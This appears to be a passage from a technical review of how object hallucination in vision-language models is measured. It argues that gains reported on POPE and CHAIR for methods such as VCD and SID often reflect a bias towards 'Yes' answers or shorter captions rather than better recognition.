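Accuracy counts a missed object and a hallucinated one as the same kind of error. Because POPE is balanced, accuracy and yes-rate together are enough to separate the two. Let H be the hit rate, the share of questions about present objects that the model answers "Yes" (POPE's recall). Let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of questions about absent objects that it answers "Yes". Every false alarm is an object hallucination. With equal numbers of both kinds of question,

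accuracy = (H + 1 − F) / 2

yes-rate = (H + F) / 2

and therefore

H = accuracy + yes-rate − 0.5

F = yes-rate − accuracy + 0.5

In the random setting on MSCOCO, greedy decoding has a hit rate H of 0.871 + 0.392 − 0.5 = 76.3 per cent and a false-alarm rate F of 0.392 − 0.871 + 0.5 = 2.1 per cent. VCD raises H to 85.0 per cent and F to 7.8 per cent. With 1,500 questions of each kind, it adds about 130 correct "Yes" answers and about 85 hallucinated ones, so accuracy rises by 1.5 points even though hallucinations more than triple. In the adversarial setting, VCD raises H from 76.2 to 85.0 per cent and F from 9.0 to 21.2 per cent. Accuracy falls because it adds more hallucinations than hits.

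Yin and colleagues do not report hit and false-alarm rates, but other results support the calculation. In Leng and colleagues' own test of VCD with greedy decoding, the published precision and recall imply that false alarms rose from 2.1 to 7.6 per cent. Bendre and colleagues counted 257 hallucinated answers to 4,500 questions about absent objects under greedy decoding, or 5.7 per cent. The formula gives the same rate from their accuracy of 85.49 per cent and yes-rate of 41.2 per cent. For VCD in the same experiment, it gives 13.2 per cent.

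### Why the subtraction favours "Yes"

On a yes/no question, only the margin m = z(Yes) − z(No) matters. Under greedy decoding the model answers "Yes" when m is positive. At α = 1, the contrastive formula turns the normal margin m and the impaired margin m′ into

m_new = 2m − m′ = m + (m − m′)

If the impaired run leans further towards "No" than the normal run, m − m′ is positive and the answer moves towards "Yes". For example, if m = −0.5 and m′ = −2, the new margin is +1 and the answer changes from "No" to "Yes", whether or not the object is there.

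Yin and colleagues found a lean towards "No" when they scored the answers LLaVA-1.5-7B gave from VCD's noisy image alone. The model answered "Yes" to 28.2 per cent of the random MSCOCO questions and 41.3 per cent of the adversarial GQA questions. On the MSCOCO questions, the noise cut the hit rate from 76.3 to 54.9 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 2.1 to 1.5 per cent. On the GQA questions, it cut the false-alarm rate from 23.0 to 19.8 per cent. VCD depends on the noisy image making the model hallucinate more, but in these tests the model hallucinated slightly less with it.

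The evidence for SID's impaired run is weaker. On MSCOCO, Yin and colleagues list an accuracy of 79.0 per cent and a yes-rate of 23.6 per cent. These figures cannot both be right, because correct "Yes" answers can make up at most 23.6 per cent of the total and correct "No" answers at most 50 per cent, which limits accuracy to 73.6 per cent. On GQA, the impaired run's yes-rate is 43.1 per cent, which is possible and about 11 points below the normal run's.

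They attribute this to noise hiding parts of the image. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clear image. As the noise grew, its count fell to three, two and none. A model that can no longer detect an object will answer "No" to a POPE question about it, which is reasonable. In the fruit example, VCD did not correct the original count of four.

However, whether the model leans towards "Yes" or "No" without the image depends on how the tester removes it. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) replaced the image in several ways for the same model and all 9,000 MSCOCO questions. The model never answered "Yes" with a uniform grey image, and did so 0.6 per cent of the time when one average token replaced every image token. When all image tokens were set to zero, it answered "Yes" every time. A method that subtracted the all-zero run would probably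 push answers towards "No". ICD, which leaves the image intact, does not push towards "Yes" either, and lowered the yes-rate from 41.3 to 40.0 per cent in Bendre and colleagues' greedy test. The shift towards "Yes" is therefore a property of VCD and SID, not of contrastive decoding in general.

### Two sham methods

Yin and colleagues built two methods meant only to produce more "Yes" answers, to show how little a POPE gain can mean. The first adds the sentence "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The second changes "No" to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities differ by less than a threshold τ. The table compares them with the contrastive methods on MSCOCO, again for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding. Hit and false-alarm rates are calculated with the formulas above.

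| Method | Accuracy, random | Hits / false alarms, random | Accuracy, adversarial | Hits / false alarms, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 87.1 | 76.3 / 2.1 | 83.6 | 76.2 / 9.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 85.0 / 7.8 | 81.9 | 85.0 / 21.2 |
| SID | 87.9 | 80.3 / 4.5 | 82.3 | 80.2 / 15.6 |
| Prompt for "Yes" | 87.6 | 77.8 / 2.6 | 83.7 | 77.7 / 10.3 |
| Near-ties to "Yes" | 89.6 | 83.8 / 4.6 | 83.6 | 83.7 / 16.5 |

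The near-tie rule beats VCD by 1.0 point in the random setting and 1.7 points in the adversarial one. The prompt has only a small effect on this model but lifts LLaVA-1.5-13B from 86.7 to 90.2 per cent in the random setting, where VCD reaches 89.2.

Equal accuracy would not prove that the sham and contrastive methods work in the same way, because a method that really recognised objects better could happen to reach the same score. Hit and false-alarm rates are more informative. In the random setting, SID and the near-tie rule have almost the same false-alarm rate, but the near-tie rule's hit rate is 3.5 points higher. The near-tie rule also needs no second run of the model. Its accuracy may be slightly overstated if Yin and colleagues tuned τ on the same questions.

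The sham methods also fail where VCD fails. On the adversarial GQA questions, the near-tie rule raises the yes-rate from 53.9 to 65.9 per cent and lowers accuracy from 80.9 to 76.4 per cent.

A shift towards "Yes" helps F1 more than it helps accuracy. In the random setting on GQA, the near-tie rule leaves accuracy unchanged at 89.4 per cent and raises false alarms from 6.1 to 13.5 per cent, yet F1 still rises from 88.9 to 89.7.

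### Threshold and sensitivity

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a change in the tendency to say "Yes" from a change in the ability to tell present objects from absent ones. It treats the model as an observer with some amount of evidence for each object, who says "Yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more hits and more false alarms from the same evidence. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard formulas:

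d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, not a logit. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the average evidence for present and for absent objects, in standard deviations of that evidence. The criterion c is the position of the threshold, which is zero for an unbiased observer and positive for one who prefers "No". For scale, *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) equates a d′ of 1 with 69 per cent balanced accuracy, 2 with 84 per cent and 3 with 93 per cent.

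For greedy decoding in the random setting, z(0.763) is 0.72 and z(0.021) is −2.03, so d′ is 2.75. The same calculation for all five methods gives these values.

| Method | d′, random | d′, adversarial | c, random | c, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.75 | 2.05 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| VCD | 2.46 | 1.84 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| SID | 2.55 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Prompt for "Yes" | 2.71 | 2.03 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
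| Near-ties to "Yes" | 2.67 | 1.96 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

VCD lowers the threshold for answering "Yes", as its higher yes-rate suggests, and its sensitivity (d′) also falls. Yin and colleagues do not report d′, so these values are calculated from their rounded percentages. The calculation assumes that every reply is "Yes" or "No", that POPE's labels are correct, and that the evidence for present and for absent objects follows normal distributions with equal spread.

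The theory also requires that a change in bias not affect sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models that had to judge whether an AI had written a text. Changing the share of AI texts stated in the prompt moved the criterion but left sensitivity about the same.

The near-tie rule can be used to check the equal-spread assumption, because it only moves the threshold and so cannot change the model's real sensitivity. The calculated d′ still falls by 0.08 in the random setting and 0.10 in the adversarial one, so falls of that size may be artefacts. VCD's falls are larger, at about 0.3 and 0.2, but VCD also moves the threshold further. Across all 21 greedy comparisons in Yin and colleagues' tables, VCD lowers d′ in 20, seven times by less than 0.1, and raises it by 0.01 in the other. These results provide no evidence that VCD helps the models tell present objects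 from absent ones, and some evidence that it makes them slightly worse at it.

### Results that point the other way

Some later tests do not show the same shift. *Revisit What You See* (2025) reports accuracy and precision for LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, and these two numbers determine the yes-rate. The table gives accuracy and the calculated yes-rate in the random setting on MSCOCO.

| Model | Greedy | VCD | SID |
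|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.1 / 49.4 | 87.2 / 50.8 | 89.7 / 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.1 / 34.3 | 84.6 / 35.2 | 86.9 / 37.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 94.5 / 47.1 | 93.0 / 47.1 | 93.0 / 47.2 |

The results for Qwen2.5-VL fit Yin and colleagues' account, since the model answers "No" far too often and both methods gain accuracy as they raise its yes-rate. InternVL3's answers are already nearly balanced. Both methods lower its accuracy by 1.5 points without changing its yes-rate, so they worsen recognition rather than just moving the threshold. The result on LLaVA-1.5 slightly favours SID, which lowers the false-alarm rate from 10.3 to 8.1 per cent and the hit rate by only 1.0 point, though the gain in accuracy is just 18 questions out of 3,000.

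The yes-rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B is also 10 points higher here than in Yin and colleagues' test of the same setting, so the model's "No" bias depends partly on the set-up, such as the wording of the question or the method of extracting the answer. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) reports that some code compares the scores of only two tokens, one for "Yes" and one for "No", that LLaVA-1.5-7B does not produce at the start of its answer. Counting eight variants instead changed adversarial F1 by 6.13 points, more than the adversarial gain reported in five of six surveyed papers. It is therefore safest to compare POPE scores within a single study.

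*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (Tong, Xia and Zhou, 2025) reports results that show a shift towards "No". With sampling, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's recall in the random setting from 72.6 to 67.9 per cent and raised its precision from 92.2 to 95.4, which corresponds to a fall in the yes-rate from 39.3 to 35.6 per cent. The accuracy with VCD was 82.3 per cent, more than 5 points below what both Leng and colleagues and Yin and colleagues measured for VCD with sampling. The implementations probably differed, and Tong and colleagues were testing VCD as a competitor to their own method, LayerCD.

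LayerCD contrasts image features from a late and an early layer of the image encoder. In the same test, it raised hits from 72.6 to 74.3 per cent and lowered false alarms from 6.1 to 2.8 per cent, which is what better recognition should produce. But the baseline was direct sampling. Plain greedy decoding in Yin and colleagues' test had more hits (76.3 per cent) and fewer false alarms (2.1 per cent) than LayerCD.

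*CONCOR* contains a similar case. Its baseline has a hit rate of 74.4 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 8.1 per cent. VCD raises these to 76.6 and 10.4 per cent and leaves accuracy unchanged. AvisC, a contrastive method that alters the image representation according to attention, raises the hit rate to 76.0 per cent and lowers the false-alarm rate to 7.0 per cent. *CONCOR* treats this as genuine suppression of hallucinations. That may be right, but removing random errors from sampled answers would also improve both rates, so AvisC still needs a comparison with greedy decoding.

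The same benchmark attributes SID's gain to a "Yes" bias because its hit rate and false-alarm rate both rise. This is too strict, because a method can lower the threshold for answering "Yes" and improve sensitivity at the same time. SID's hit rate rises by 4.0 points and its false-alarm rate by only 0.8, and its sensitivity (d′) increases from 2.05 to 2.13.

### A test inside the network

Bendre and colleagues measured the margin between "Yes" and "No" at every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B on the 9,000 MSCOCO questions, for both the normal and the impaired run. They used the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's hidden state into the model's final output step, as if that layer were the last. The difference between the two runs' margins is the shift that contrastive decoding adds at α = 1.

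A method that targets hallucinations should push the answer away from "Yes" when the object is absent and leave it alone when the object is present. Bendre and colleagues took the questions that the model had answered "Yes", 3,453 correctly and about 260 wrongly, and measured how well a method's shift in the answer separates the two groups. They used the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination is pushed away from "Yes" more strongly than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The shifts are in log-odds, and positive values favour "Yes".

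| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Mean shift, hallucinated answers | Mean shift, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 (0.49 to 0.55) | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 (0.60 to 0.67) | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 (0.66 to 0.72) | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's shift does not measurably separate the groups, and it makes the model more confident in nearly all of its hallucinations. ICD's shift goes in the right direction, but the difference between the groups is only 0.11, while the median margin on these questions is 3.16, so it can hardly change an answer. SID's shift separates the groups somewhat, with a difference of 1.5, but it also pushes most hallucinations towards "Yes".

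The model's hidden states contain information that a better correction could use. From layer 8 onwards, a probe could tell from them whether the object was in the image, with an AUC of 0.958. However, the impaired runs retained much of this information, with AUCs between 0.777 and 0.940, so Bendre and colleagues argue that the subtraction largely cancels it.

An AUC near 0.5 could also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect a real effect. To rule this out, they built an oracle shift, which uses the probe's estimate to push against "Yes" when the object is probably absent. Its AUC was about 0.89. They then added a selective component to each method's own shift and increased it until the test detected it. For VCD, a component of 0.15 was enough, about one twenty-fourth of the average size of VCD's shift. The test would therefore have detected even a fairly weak preference for correct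 answers.

In their simplest experiment, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with a single number, added to the margin of every question. The best constant, +0.84, raised accuracy from 85.49 to 86.86 per cent. VCD and ICD both scored 85.04 and SID 85.89. Adding 0.84 means answering "Yes" whenever its probability exceeds 30 per cent, so this is the near-tie rule with τ at about 0.4. They picked the constant on the test questions, which favours it. But they also tried using each method's own average shift as the constant, which requires no knowledge of the right answers. This raised VCD's score to 86.48 and SID's to 86.43, and lowered ICD's to 84.93. For VCD, letting the shift vary from question to question therefore lowers accuracy by 1.4 points.

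The paper goes too far when it describes the contrast as shifting the margin uniformly. VCD's average shift is +1.23 over all questions but about +3.6 over those answered "Yes", which implies an average of about −0.4 over those answered "No". The contrast thus tends to strengthen the answer the model already preferred. The selectivity test also leaves out the questions answered "No", where VCD makes most of its changes. The analysis covers only one model on one benchmark.

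### Is it useful to correct a "No" bias?

A defender of VCD can reply that missing an object is also an error. With greedy decoding in the random setting, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers "No" for 23.7 per cent of the objects that are present and "Yes" for 2.1 per cent of those that are absent. If both errors are equally bad, it should answer "Yes" more often.

Some developers openly try to correct a model's bias towards "Yes" or "No". Zhang and colleagues presented one of their methods as calibration. It divides the model's answer probabilities by those it gives for the same question without an image, so that a question without an image would get an even split between "Yes" and "No". Most of the benefit came on questions where the model had low confidence. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) reports the gap between the yes-rate and the balanced rate alongside accuracy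 and F1, and treats a smaller gap as an improvement.

The reply is right about accuracy on POPE, but it changes the claim. Developers offered VCD as a remedy for hallucination, and on these questions it produces more hallucinations and fewer omissions. Whether it reduces total errors depends on how often people ask about present objects. In the random setting, VCD makes fewer errors than greedy decoding only if more than about 40 per cent of questions concern present objects. In the adversarial setting, the figure is about 58 per cent. POPE fixes the share at 50 per cent, and a user who mostly asks about absent objects would be better off without VCD.

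The bias also differs between tests. On NaturalBench, which pairs similar images and questions so that the right answers differ, *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL favour "Yes", even when the correct answer is "No". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) studies the same tendency in LLaVA-1.5-7B on six benchmarks of paired prompts. A fixed push towards "Yes" would add to these errors. A developer who wants calibration can instead choose a threshold using held-out questions from the intended use. This requires one number and no second run of the model.

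## Does a lower CHAIR score mean fewer mistakes or shorter captions?

The same model can get a CHAIR score more than twice as high in one paper as in another. With greedy decoding and no added method, Yin and colleagues report a CHAIR_S of 21.6, while Bendre and colleagues report 50.0 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Yin and colleagues do not name the model they used for captioning, but the MME scores listed beside the captioning results fit LLaVA-1.5, so both figures probably describe the same model. The 28-point gap is far larger than the effect of any method in either paper.

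Caption length is again the most likely cause, although Yin and colleagues don't say how they chose their images, and that choice could also contribute. Another experiment shows how much the token limit alone can change CHAIR scores. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to "Describe this image in detail" for 400 MSCOCO images and cut off its greedily decoded captions at three different token limits. CHAIR scores are percentages.

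| Token cap | Average words | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 | 28.0 | 10.7 |
| 80 | 60.8 | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| 128 | 84.2 | 51.3 | 17.9 |

Every row uses the same model, instruction and images. Bendre and colleagues' 50.0 is close to the result at 128 tokens, and Yin and colleagues' 21.6 is below the result at 64. Yin and colleagues therefore probably used a low token limit or an instruction that produces short captions. A different sample of images may shift CHAIR_S by a few points, but is unlikely to account for the 28-point gap between the two papers.

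### More objects, more chances to be wrong

Suppose each object mention is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. A caption with n mentions then contains at least one error, which is enough to count against it in CHAIR_S, with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each object mention independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a caption with three mentions has a 27 per cent chance of containing an error, and one with eight has a 57 per cent chance. A method that merely cut captions from eight mentions to three would therefore more than halve CHAIR_S, the share of captions with at least one error. CHAIR_I, the share of mentions that are wrong, would stay at 10 per cent because each mention would be no more reliable than before.

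Caption length leaves CHAIR_I unaffected only if every mention is equally likely to be wrong. Suppose instead that the first three mentions are each wrong 5 per cent of the time and the next five 20 per cent. The full caption then has an expected CHAIR_I of (3 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.20) / 8 = 14.4 per cent. Stopping after three mentions lowers CHAIR_I to 5 per cent and CHAIR_S from 72 to 14 per cent.

The baseline CHAIR_I is 7.2 in Yin and colleagues' test and 13.9 in Bendre and colleagues' test, so Bendre and colleagues' longer captions probably contain a larger share of wrong objects as well as more objects.

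### Are later mentions riskier?

Sandhu and colleagues tested three caps on caption length, so the risk of hallucination can be compared between earlier and later text. Greedy decoding always produces the same text, so a caption stopped at 64 tokens is the beginning of the same caption stopped at 128. At the 64-token cap, captions averaged 49.5 words and 28 per cent contained a hallucination, a risk of about 0.7 per cent per word. The higher cap added an average of 34.7 words, and 32 per cent of the captions that had been free of hallucinations acquired one there, a risk of about 1.1 per cent per added word.

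The rise in CHAIR_I is steeper. If object mentions grow in proportion to words, CHAIR counted about 28 per cent of the mentions in the added text as wrong, compared with 11 per cent in the first part. These figures are estimates from the averages, because Sandhu and colleagues do not report them.

One likely reason is that models describe the obvious things first. In *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that object words later in a caption tend to refer to objects that are smaller in the image. They also cite two earlier studies in which hallucinations became more frequent towards the end of a caption.

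A second reason is that models rely more on their own text and less on the image as captions grow, according to 2025 work cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). In an example from Feng and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 counted five people after writing a sentence containing the word "several". When the researchers hid that sentence from the model, its most likely count fell to four.

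Position encoding may add to this. Many models use rotary position encoding, which tends to weaken attention between distant tokens. Xing, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, pasted objects at different places in an image and asked the model whether they were there. With the usual order of image tokens, the top left corner is farthest from the question. The model gave 1,013 correct answers for objects there and more than 1,500 for some positions lower down. When Xing and colleagues trained a second model with the order reversed, it did better on objects in the upper part of the image instead. Each new word in a caption is also farther from the image, so later words might be less accurate for the same reason. This is an inference, because the experiment tested yes/no questions, not captions.

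However, some of the apparent risk comes from errors in CHAIR. Feng and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 caption 500 MSCOCO images and checked by hand the objects that CHAIR flagged as hallucinated. They judged more than 55 per cent of the flags unjustified. Some captions used an object word without claiming that the object was there, such as by mentioning seats for passengers or saying there were no cars. In other cases the object, such as a laptop's keyboard, was visible but missing from the reference captions. Both problems get worse as captions become more detailed.

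Feng and colleagues propose a rival metric, and their count depends on their own judgement and their own version of CHAIR. Still, if even half of their objections hold, CHAIR rises with caption length partly because it counts some correct details as errors. A method that shortens captions would then also lower its score by avoiding these false positives.

### What a change of instruction can do

In the 2023 tests that led them to design POPE, Li and colleagues compared the prompts "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image", which a person would take to mean much the same. The table gives the average caption length, then CHAIR_S.

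| Model | "Short caption" | "Brief description" |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 64.3 / 32.7 | 90.7 / 62.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 / 25.4 | 98.5 / 76.8 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 / 15.0 | 45.7 / 36.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 / 9.5 | 116.2 / 31.5 |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 / 3.7 | 7.5 / 3.4 |

The first four models wrote longer captions under the second request, and their CHAIR_S scores roughly doubled or tripled. InstructBLIP wrote about eight words either way, and its score hardly changed. The second request also reversed the order of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR_I. Length does not explain all the differences between models, since MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest captions under the second request and still scored far better than LLaVA.

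InstructBLIP's low score depends on short captions. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a CHAIR_S of 3.1 when InstructBLIP was asked for a short caption and 60.9 when it was asked for a detailed description. CHAIR_I rose from 2.4 to 27.0. For mPLUG-Owl, the same change raised CHAIR_S only from 60.6 to 71.4. Li and colleagues had measured a short-caption score of only 25.4 for a model of that name with an identically worded prompt, perhaps because the model version or token cap differed.

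Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether instructions alone could reduce hallucination in detailed captions. They wrote eleven warnings, such as a request to describe only what is clearly visible, and placed one at random before each instruction. InstructBLIP's CHAIR_S fell from 59.1 to 45.1 and its CHAIR_I from 25.8 to 20.9. This improvement is larger than any contrastive method achieved in the re-tests, and the warnings required neither a second run nor access to the model's scores.

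But they do not report how long these captions were, and one of the warnings was to keep to the central objects and avoid unnecessary details. Object recall also fell, from 71.3 to 63.1 per cent. At least part of the gain therefore probably came from the model describing less. Developers whose method beats an ordinary instruction should also compare it with an instruction to be cautious.

In the same paper, shorter captions explain less than half of one gain. Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP with a reward for naming the right objects and not missing any, which cut CHAIR_S from 59.1 to 17.8. The average caption also shrank from 110 to 81 tokens. If the original model were equally likely to hallucinate an object at every token, shortening its captions by that much would lower CHAIR_S to about 48. Even if hallucinations were twice as likely in the last 29 tokens as in the rest, the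 score would still be about 41. However, the training targeted the same list of objects that the test uses.

### A case in full: 32 attention heads

Sandhu and colleagues' own method is a useful case because, unlike most developers, they report caption length, object recall and results at several token caps. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. Sandhu and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words, switched off these candidates one at a time, and measured how the probability of the hallucinated word changed. They selected the 32 heads with the largest effect.

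They then changed the behaviour of these heads in two ways. The first was to train a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, while keeping the original model fixed. The training rewarded captions written by people over the model's own hallucinated ones. The combined method is therefore not training-free.

The second is a controller that works only during generation. At each step it computes g, the average share of the 32 heads' attention that falls on the image. If g is below a threshold θ, it lowers the logit of every word on a list of objects by

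λ · (θ − g)

With the paper's settings of λ = 10 and θ = 0.08, the reduction is at most 0.8, which cuts the odds of an object word relative to other words by a factor of up to 2.2. The controller can therefore change which word is chosen when the probabilities are close, but rarely when the model strongly favors an object word.

| Condition | Average words | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy baseline | 61.1 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
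| Controller only | 62.1 | 31.0 | 14.1 |
| Adapter only | 27.6 | 26.5 | 10.4 |
| Adapter and controller | 29.6 | 23.0 | 9.6 |

Used alone, the controller is training-free and leaves caption length unchanged, so shorter captions cannot explain its gain. But the gain is small. The fall in CHAIR_I could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21), and the 6-point fall in CHAIR_S shrinks to 1.3 points when captions are capped at 64 tokens and to 2.0 points when they are capped at 128.

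The adapter has a much larger effect and halves caption length. Sandhu and colleagues point out that the human captions used in training were shorter than the model's, so training also taught the model to be brief. With both parts, object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The captions lost half their words but only a tenth of the objects they had correctly named, which suggests that many of the lost words had not named anything new.

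The choice of heads affects the score. In a control on a separate set of 200 images, an adapter on 32 random heads in the same layers left CHAIR_S at 40.0, no better than the baseline, while the adapter on the selected heads lowered it to 10.0. The paper gives no caption lengths for this control, so the selected heads may just be the ones through which training can shorten captions. Sandhu and colleagues accept that the control does not prove better use of the image.

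### Why a shared token cap is not enough

Sandhu and colleagues tested whether shorter captions explain the result by giving every method the same token cap. At 64 tokens, the combined method still lowered CHAIR_S from 28.0 to 21.5, a 23 per cent reduction. At 128 tokens, the reduction was 58 per cent. They conclude that truncation does not fully explain the gain, but acknowledge that caption lengths still differ.

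A cap sets only a maximum, so captions can still differ in length. A 64-token cap cut the baseline's captions to an average of 49.5 words, but the combined method's averaged 27.9 words, and most ended before reaching the cap. A length effect would also produce the growing gap, because a higher cap lets the baseline continue into riskier text. The headline comparison probably had a cap too. Its baseline captions average 61.1 words, close to the 60.8 under an 80-token cap, while the same model averages 84.2 words under a 128-token cap.

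The baseline's results allow a rough estimate of the length effect. After 49.5 words, 72 per cent of its captions were free of hallucinations. If the risk per word is constant up to that point, the share still free after w words is 0.72^(w/49.5). The last column of the table applies this formula to the combined method's average caption length.

| Token cap | Baseline: words / CHAIR_S | Combined method: words / CHAIR_S | Baseline cut to the method's length (estimated CHAIR_S) |
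|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 49.5 / 28.0 | 27.9 / 21.5 | 17 |
| 80 | 60.8 / 36.5 | 29.6 / 23.0 | 18 |
| 128 | 84.2 / 51.3 | 43.7 / 21.5 | 25 |

On this estimate, cutting the baseline captions short would do better than the method at the two lower caps and would account for almost nine tenths of the gain at 128 tokens. The estimate may be unfair to the method, because the method's captions are complete and probably name more objects in 28 words than the first 28 words of a long description do. Still, shorter captions alone could explain the gain under a shared cap.

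The combined method's CHAIR_S scores are also inconsistent: 21.5 at 64 tokens, 23.0 at 80 and 21.5 again at 128. If these were the same greedy captions cut off at different points, CHAIR_S could not fall as the cap rises, because a longer caption keeps every error in its shorter version. Some setting must have differed between the runs.

The same experiment included two training-free methods, VCD and SPIN. VCD's captions were about as long as the baseline's at every cap, and its CHAIR_S was 1.0 point worse at 64 tokens, 2.0 worse at 80 and 0.3 better at 128. SPIN, which suppresses heads that pay little attention to the image, was slightly worse than the baseline at the two lower caps. At 128 tokens it improved CHAIR_S from 51.3 to 47.5, but its captions were also six words shorter, at 78.2 words. Interpolating between the baseline's results at 80 and 128 tokens gives a CHAIR_S of 47.8 for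 captions of that length, so the shorter length accounts for nearly all of SPIN's improvement.

Length can also make a method look worse than it is. Under greedy decoding, Yin and colleagues found that VCD raised CHAIR_S from 21.6 to 25.4 and SID raised it to 24.9. They don't report caption lengths, but at the risk per word estimated above, seven or eight more words would be enough to cause VCD's increase. Longer captions are an unlikely explanation for VCD, because lengths were nearly equal in Sandhu and colleagues' test, but no comparable length data are available for SID.

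### Three ways to match captions

The simplest remedy is to cut both captions of an image to the length of the shorter one and score what remains. This needs no new runs of the model and compares both methods over the same number of words. But it discards the later text, where hallucinations seem to be most frequent, so a method that improves only the end of long captions would show no gain. Truncation also favours captions that name their first object late, since an introductory phrase uses up words without the risk of naming an object that isn't in the image.

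Matching on the number of objects avoids that last problem. A tester can take the first k different objects in each caption and count how many are wrong. Because k is fixed, a method cannot improve its score by naming fewer objects, and fewer wrong objects means more correct ones. But captions with fewer than k objects drop out of the comparison, and these may come mainly from the more cautious method or from simpler images. A method could also do well by naming large, obvious objects first, so the tester should repeat the comparison for several values of k.

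A regression can adjust for length while using every caption in full. Leavitt and colleagues used one to test whether models trained on data selected by their company were more accurate than models trained on the original data, or only briefer. They estimated the probability of a correct answer from the training data, output length, benchmark and model size, and allowed the effect of length to be nonlinear. At equal length, the models trained on the selected data were right 17.6 percentage points more often. For captions, a similar regression could estimate the probability of a hallucinated object, with the decoding method in place of the training data.

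Regression works only where both methods produce captions of similar length. Leavitt and colleagues excluded one comparison because only 2.2 per cent of the other model's responses fell within the central range of their own model's lengths. A regression would still have produced an estimate, but it would have depended almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. Sandhu and colleagues' test might have the same problem, because the two methods' captions averaged 28 and 50 words.

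Even when a method's caption lengths overlap enough with the baseline's, captions of equal length can come from different kinds of image. If the method shortens most captions, those that remain long probably describe crowded scenes, while the baseline's captions of the same length describe ordinary ones. At every length, the method is then scored on harder images than the baseline and looks worse than it is. Comparing the two captions of the same image avoids this.

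Dividing hallucinations by caption length can give a different verdict from dividing them by the number of objects named. In Leavitt and colleagues' test of detailed captions, their selected data shortened captions by 59 per cent and reduced hallucinated mentions per caption by 19 per cent. They attribute the reduction to brevity and describe the accuracy per character as similar, but their figures imply about twice as many hallucinated mentions per character (0.81 / 0.41). The share of claims that the reference captions supported rose by 1.8 points. The shorter captions evidently made more claims per character, so they look worse per character but slightly better per claim. For object hallucination, the number of objects is the better basis, because a caption cannot hallucinate an object without naming one.

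### Shorter captions can contain more

Length is often a poor stand-in for content, though all of this treats it as one. In *When More Words Say Less*, Kapur, Hawkins and Kreiss (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to help write two kinds of longer description for each of 5,000 MSCOCO images. One kind restated a human caption in more words, and the other combined details from all five human captions. They measured specificity by how high an automatic matching score ranked the right image in the full set. On average, the right image ranked 12th for the detailed descriptions and 34th for the wordy ones. When 30 people compared descriptions of similar length, they preferred the detailed kind.

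Long captions may also make fewer claims than their length suggests. Leavitt and colleagues found that captions from Qwen3.5-4B averaged 5,229 characters and 18 factual claims, while those from InternVL3.5-4B averaged 752 characters and 13.3 claims. When they counted every content word missing from the human captions as an error, the models with the longest captions scored worst. That relation disappeared when a language model judged each claim separately. The judge saw only the human captions, not the image, and CHAIR counts a fixed list of objects instead of all words, so the result may not fully apply to CHAIR.

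How a tester shortens captions also matters. Kapur and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini either to be as concise as possible or to stay within 200 characters. Asking for concision made descriptions shorter and slightly more specific than making no request. At equal length, descriptions written under the 200-character limit were less specific, perhaps because the model had not selected what to leave out. Captions cut off mid-sentence by a token cap are therefore a weak baseline for a method that writes short, complete ones. A stronger baseline is the unmodified model instructed to write equally short captions.

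## Do methods that hallucinate less also leave out objects that are there?

A caption can stay the same length but name fewer objects if it comments on colour or atmosphere instead. This improves its CHAIR score, but object recall falls if the omitted objects are in the image, so the two scores should be reported together.

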